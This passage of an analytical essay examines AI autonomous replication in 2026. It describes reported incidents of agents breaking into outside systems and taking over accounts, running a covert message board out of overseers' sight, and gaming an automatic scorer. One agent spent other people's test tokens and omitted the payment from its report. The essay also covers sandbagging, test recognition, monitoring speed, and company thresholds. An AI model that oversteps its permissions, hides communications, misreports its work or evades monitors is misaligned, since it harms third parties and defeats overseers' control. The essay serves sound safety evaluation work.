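|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba-linked agent | Used training processors for mining, according to the paper | None reported | Opened an outside connection, but the firewall raised alerts | None reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Failed to get money, but opened accounts and entered outside systems | None reported | No attempt to hide | None reported |
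| The other three Claude incidents | Entered outside systems | None reported | No attempt to hide | None reported |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Took over accounts and ran programs on others' servers | None reported | Restored communication after a clean-up | Shared discoveries and tools, with no reported change to weights |

### Other disclosures

On 4 August AISI reported that agents in its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, the models under test tried to trick people into adding malware to an open-source project. Fortune (2026) also describes agents running on a Mythos model that created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. Anthropic found no such concealment in its own four cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)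 notes that AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so again the model did not have to break out.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies. Willison (2026) notes that this was the first known breakout by a Google AI.

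In October, OpenAI disclosed a small incident that is unusually relevant to the money stage. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a model that had to get a trading app running on a test version of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. The model needed test tokens to pay the network's fees and could not get any for free. It checked 362 wallets whose recovery phrases were public, found one with enough tokens and spent them. In its reasoning, it considered whether it had permission, then decided that spending the tokens was acceptable because they had no cash value.

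The model ran short of funds, found somebody else's and used them to finish its assigned task. It then stopped, and it made no copies of itself. Its final report left out the payment, which OpenAI discovered three months later in an audit. The sum was practically worthless, so the case doesn't show that a model would steal real money.

### What the agents were after

Fortune (2026) objected to early coverage of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards, and because the models were working on a hacking test that people had set them rather than a goal they had chosen. Both points are correct, and they count strongly against reading the attack as an attempt by the models to free themselves. They count less against the possibility that an agent would start the pipeline as a means to completing a task, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging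 Face.

The reduced safeguards made a large difference. OpenAI found in a later test that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often a model in ordinary use would behave this way, but a better one to what might happen if somebody ran a similar model without those protections.

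Most of what investigators know about models' motives comes from the reasoning that models write before they act. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, objects that this text may not reflect how a model actually reached its decision. For example, Anthropic said in July that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, as their reasoning repeatedly stated. It withdrew that explanation in its fuller assessment and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let them continue.

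Experiments can avoid some of this difficulty. Anthropic restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate in a real setting is uncertain.

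Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases. Greenblatt found that agents most often joined the Hugging Face attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They recruited "sacrificial" agents that would end their own runs early and report how the scorer reacted, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive. None of these disclosures establishes that a model tried to replicate or gather resources for aims of its own.

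The closest thing to such an aim arose among agents acting as a group. OpenAI reports that some of them stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. One noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". A second hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

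A goal could spread between AI agents through messages without anyone copying model weights. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argues that if personal assistants passed on instructions through email and shared documents, as these agents did through the software store, they would have "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". Each assistant would already be running at its owner's expense, so spreading the instructions would not require earning money, renting compute or installing a model.

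## What evidence would show progress

By December 2026 some agents had broken into real companies and others had copied models between laboratory machines, but no known system had done both and also earned enough money to cover its own costs. Most new results will cover only part of the replication process. Their strength as evidence of progress will depend mainly on how much the testers supplied and how well defended the targets were.

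### From a helped step to a case in the world

From weakest to strongest, the main kinds of evidence are:

1. An agent passes one stage with a person's help.
2. An agent passes one stage unaided.
3. An agent completes several stages in a row in a laboratory.
4. An agent does the same against realistic defences.
5. A group of copies pays for itself and replaces its losses for months.
6. A system does all this in the world without anyone telling it to.

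The order reflects how likely each result would be from a system that could not run the pipeline. Let *C* mean that a system can run it, and let *E* be a new test result. Then

$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(\bar{C}\mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\bar{C})} \times \frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \bar{C})}$$

where the bar over *C* means "cannot", and the last fraction is the strength of the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer starts out 10 per cent confident that a model can run the pipeline. Nearly all capable models (95 per cent) would install a copy with an expert's help, but so would most incapable ones (80 per cent), so a pass raises the observer's confidence only to about 12 per cent. If 90 per cent of capable models and 30 per cent of incapable ones could join three stages on weak machines, a pass would raise it to 25 per cent. Against well-defended machines, perhaps 70 per cent of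 capable models would pass but only 5 per cent of the others, and a pass would raise it to 61 per cent.

Google DeepMind's 2024 tests measured steps that models attempted with help, while RepliBench measured steps they attempted without it. Palisade, Guan and colleagues, and Anthropic's Frontier Red Team have since combined several stages in laboratory tests, but without realistic defences. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, for example, each target website had a single, easily exploited vulnerability and no other protection.

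A more convincing experiment would use machines with ordinary security software and staff who respond to alerts. Someone other than the agent's builders would choose the machines, and most would be hard to break into. The researchers would report how long the defenders took to notice the agent, as well as how many copies appeared. They would also need to account for more than one way of copying. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent decided to download the weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from the first machine, so a defender watching only for large transfers between the two machines would have missed it.

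Speed of detection could matter a good deal. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes new monitoring at OpenAI that is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and uses about 20 per cent more compute. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy, so an alert that fast would often come before the first copy was running. But this kind of monitoring reads the model's internal activity, which only the organisation running the model can do, so a hosting company that rents a server to a stranger could not use it.

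The best models may already be able to do the hacking part of a harder test. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The announcement did not cover replication. Astra's weights are private, so it would have to steal them to copy itself. Otherwise, it could install somebody else's model, as Claude did for Palisade.

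One profitable week from a self-funding agent would be weak evidence, because in the earlier example a copy needed ten days to pay for its replacement. Three months would be stronger evidence, since it would cover about nine replacements and probably a change in rents or customers. A laboratory could test the economics without releasing the agent. The testers would own the servers, charge the agent market rent out of its real earnings, and start another copy only when it had paid the set-up cost, up to a limit of three or four copies. This wouldn't test whether the agent can open accounts or survive attempts to remove it, but it would test whether a copy can earn more than it costs to run, which none of the online trials has shown.

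An unprompted case would be the strongest evidence only if the model also earned money and copied itself. If a model tried to copy itself on its own initiative but failed at the first firewall, that would be strong evidence of propensity but would reveal little about capability. A profitable, self-copying agent run by a criminal would demonstrate capability, but it would leave open whether a model would do the same unprompted. Palisade's paper cites 2024 experiments in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to outside servers after learning that they would be replaced, but researchers had staged the situation. The Hugging Face attack was real and unprompted, as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms, but it involved no known copying of weights.

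### The stages in December 2026

The durations in the second column are rough suggestions.

| Stage | Result that would count as progress | Best result so far | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making money | Three months of income above the cost of compute, with nobody approving or delivering the work | Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales worth $698 across five online businesses, at a loss | Profit after compute costs without staff |
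| Getting compute | An agent opens its own account, rents a suitable server with its own earnings and keeps it for several billing periods | Good results on cloud providers' websites in RepliBench; in real incidents, agents ran programs on other people's servers | Renting with money the agent earned |
| Installing copies | Several generations on ordinary defended machines that the researchers did not prepare | Three copies in a chain on weak servers; a worm on about 20 of 33 simulated company machines | Repeated success against realistic defences |
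| Adapting and improving | Updates that keep raising results on new tasks for months, using compute the copies pay for | Shared notes raised small agents' installation success from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent | Useful retraining outside a laboratory |
| Avoiding shutdown | Copies survive several weeks of effort by a skilled team to remove them | OpenAI's agents restored their message board the day a rebuild wiped it | Survival once people are trying to remove the agents |

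These results come from different systems, so together they don't show what any one system can do. Claude Fable 5.2 made the sales, but its weights are private. Qwen3.6-27B made the chain of three copies, and anyone can download it, but nobody has published a trial of it running a business.

The last row has the least evidence because OpenAI's rebuild was a repair, not an attempt to remove the agents. A good test of survival would be expensive because it needs skilled defenders for weeks, but it could run entirely on an isolated network.

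### How a result can mislead

When testers complete a step for an agent, the result may overstate what the agent can do alone, because that step might have stopped it. Suppose testers open a bank account for an agent, which then passes each of four other stages 90 per cent of the time. It completes the test about 66 per cent of the time. If it could open an account by itself only one time in twenty, it would complete the whole sequence about 3 per cent of the time. But 66 per cent is the better estimate when a criminal launches the agent, because the criminal can open the account too.

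Testing on poorly secured machines inflates an agent's success rate, and no standard adjustment can correct for this. An agent that gets into 80 per cent of easy machines might get into half of ordinary ones, or none. Researchers could test the agent at three or four levels of difficulty and measure how quickly its success rate falls. That would be more informative than raising the score on easy machines from 80 to 90 per cent.

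Low scores can be just as misleading, because the model may have refused the task or the testing may have been poor. Palisade presented its task to GPT-5.4 in seven ways, including as a hacking competition and as a safety evaluation, and the model still refused in 46 of 82 runs. In a review of its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several answers, but it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

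OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use, but it also allows some tests to rule out a dangerous level of ability. A lower bound alone can't rule anything out, so testers have to judge whether a model failed by such a wide margin that a better scaffold would not have changed the result. This judgement can be wrong. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

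Some models recognise that they are being tested. A model may then hold back, as some did in RepliBench when they noticed that their surroundings were simulated, or go further than it otherwise would because it concludes that nobody real can get hurt. A tester who sees only the score can't tell which has happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger covert abilities. Where a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) suggests using a conservative upper estimate of its ability.

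The possibility that a model is underperforming on purpose is a reason to doubt failed replication tests much more than successful ones. A model can deliberately fail to install a copy, but it can't easily fake a success if the testers switch off the original machine and check that the new one still answers.

Palisade's chain across four servers was a single run, which shows that such a chain is possible but not that an agent can complete one reliably. To be 95 per cent sure that an agent succeeds at least nine times in ten, testers would need about 29 successful runs in a row. Showing that a model can't do something takes even more runs. GPT-5 made no working copies in 47 runs without refusals, but a model with a true success rate of 6 per cent would have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same result. Palisade measured a 6 per cent success rate for Claude Opus 4, so the two models may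 have been equally good at the task.

Testers would need about 300 consecutive failures to be 95 per cent sure that the true success rate is below 1 per cent. Even a 1 per cent rate could be enough for a population of AIs that can keep trying, because 300 independent attempts would give it a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

### Thresholds, 2023 to 2026

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds and describe what the company will do when a model reaches them. Autonomous replication was prominent in the early frameworks. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, made it one of the triggers for ASL-3, a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft of the model's weights.

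According to METR's November 2024 post, in a copy kept by the Longterm Wiki, 27 countries at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit agreed on thresholds at which models could pose severe risks without suitable safeguards. These included autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had put replication tests into their frameworks. The summit text METR quotes includes no task or score that would show a model had reached this ability.

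Anthropic removed its trigger in two steps. According to Palisade's paper, version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, made replication a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3 protections. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped replication from those thresholds. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, on 2 December.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, none of them specifically for replication. They cover help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes positions, and automated research. A model that copied itself out of the company might fall under the misalignment threshold if its escape made a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.

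OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It had tracked replication as part of a category called "model autonomy". The new framework split that category, keeping self-improvement tracked and moving replication and long-range autonomy to a list of research categories. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes these research categories as areas that could pose severe risks but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. The framework requires safeguards when a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level in a tracked category. For replication, the listed response is to consider making it a tracked category.

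OpenAI's definition of replication is also very demanding. A model must be able to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, without using abilities that OpenAI tracks in other categories. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A population of AI agents that took all the $2.9 billion lost to business email compromise in 2023 would fall far short of that threshold. An agent that hacked its way from machine to machine, as Palisade's did, would probably count under cybersecurity instead.

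OpenAI may soon replace this framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August 2026, cites two recent warnings: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Constantin reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework the same day because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The April 2025 version was apparently still the latest one published in early December.

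OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, does cover resource acquisition. The highest of its three tiers for loss of control includes, as one example, a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", which is close to stages 2 and 5 of the pipeline. But the tier also requires a model to outperform the best human experts on most complex projects, and OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except for the part about self-improvement.

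Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon assessed whether AI was speeding up research, but it does not show whether a separate replication test still affects the company's decisions.

### Why companies watch research ability instead

The two companies now measure self-improvement mainly by its effect on their own research. Anthropic's threshold can be met in two ways. Models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI capabilities could improve twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. "Twice as fast" means two years' progress in one, so if normal progress multiplied effective compute by 9 in a year, the doubled pace would multiply it by 81.

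OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is more demanding than Anthropic's threshold. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by cutting the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. A company whose rate of progress had doubled could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's.

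Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met its own threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

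Research ability is worth watching because a model that speeds up AI research brings every other dangerous ability closer, including replication. Anthropic adds that AI research suits current models' strengths and is easier to assess than their work in other fields. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how they divide up their compute. The last two would also help reveal a rogue deployment.

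Tests of general autonomy might also substitute for direct tests of replication. If one skill limits most stages of the pipeline, a broad test of that skill would give warning of replication without anyone having to build simulated banks. Anthropic's 2024 autonomy tests used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Such tasks would no longer distinguish between the best models, since METR now measures time horizons of up to 27 hours. METR introduced the term autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) in 2023, but much of its prominent work in 2026 has been on time horizons, research acceleration and rogue deployments inside companies.

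Research ability is not obviously easier to measure, though. Checking whether a copied model answers on a new machine is much simpler. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its earlier research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. This is even harder for outsiders. In its October assessment of the company, METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, but its range of 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle whether the company's progress has more than doubled in speed.

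### The case for a separate threshold

People who follow these frameworks disagreed about OpenAI's decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new research categories a good addition. Mowshowitz strongly disliked the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He argued that autonomy and replication both needed tracking at the top level, because autonomy was developing rapidly and RepliBench, published the same week, showed models getting close to replication.

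OpenAI's stated reason was that the threat models (accounts of how these abilities would lead to harm) were not yet mature enough. To become a tracked category, an ability must be measurable and have a plausible path to harm that is severe, was not possible with the tools of 2021, and is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Measurement has improved a lot since April 2025, because several groups have built replication tests with clear results. It is also easy to argue that a model whose weights are public could cause permanent harm. The case for severity is still the weakest, since a large population of copies might do nothing worse than ordinary fraud.

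I think the better argument for a separate threshold is that small models could cross it first. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one processor and made working copies in a third of Palisade's runs without refusals. Nobody expects it to replace a laboratory's research staff, so a threshold based on research would give no warning about it. A general autonomy score might also miss it if the model did poorly on most long tasks but had a good scaffold for replication.

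A developer could investigate a model more fully once it passes half of a set of difficult tasks unaided, without waiting for proof that it can run the whole pipeline. The tasks could include completing a $2,000 freelance job, setting up a large model from sparse documentation and repairing an installation after a supplier changes its service. The fuller investigation would include a test against realistic defences. This threshold would produce some false alarms, because a model could pass half the tasks and still be unable to support itself. A false alarm would mean extra testing and perhaps tighter security for a company that keeps its weights private. It would delay a developer about to publish its weights, but that developer's only chance to investigate is before release, because it can't recall the weights afterwards.
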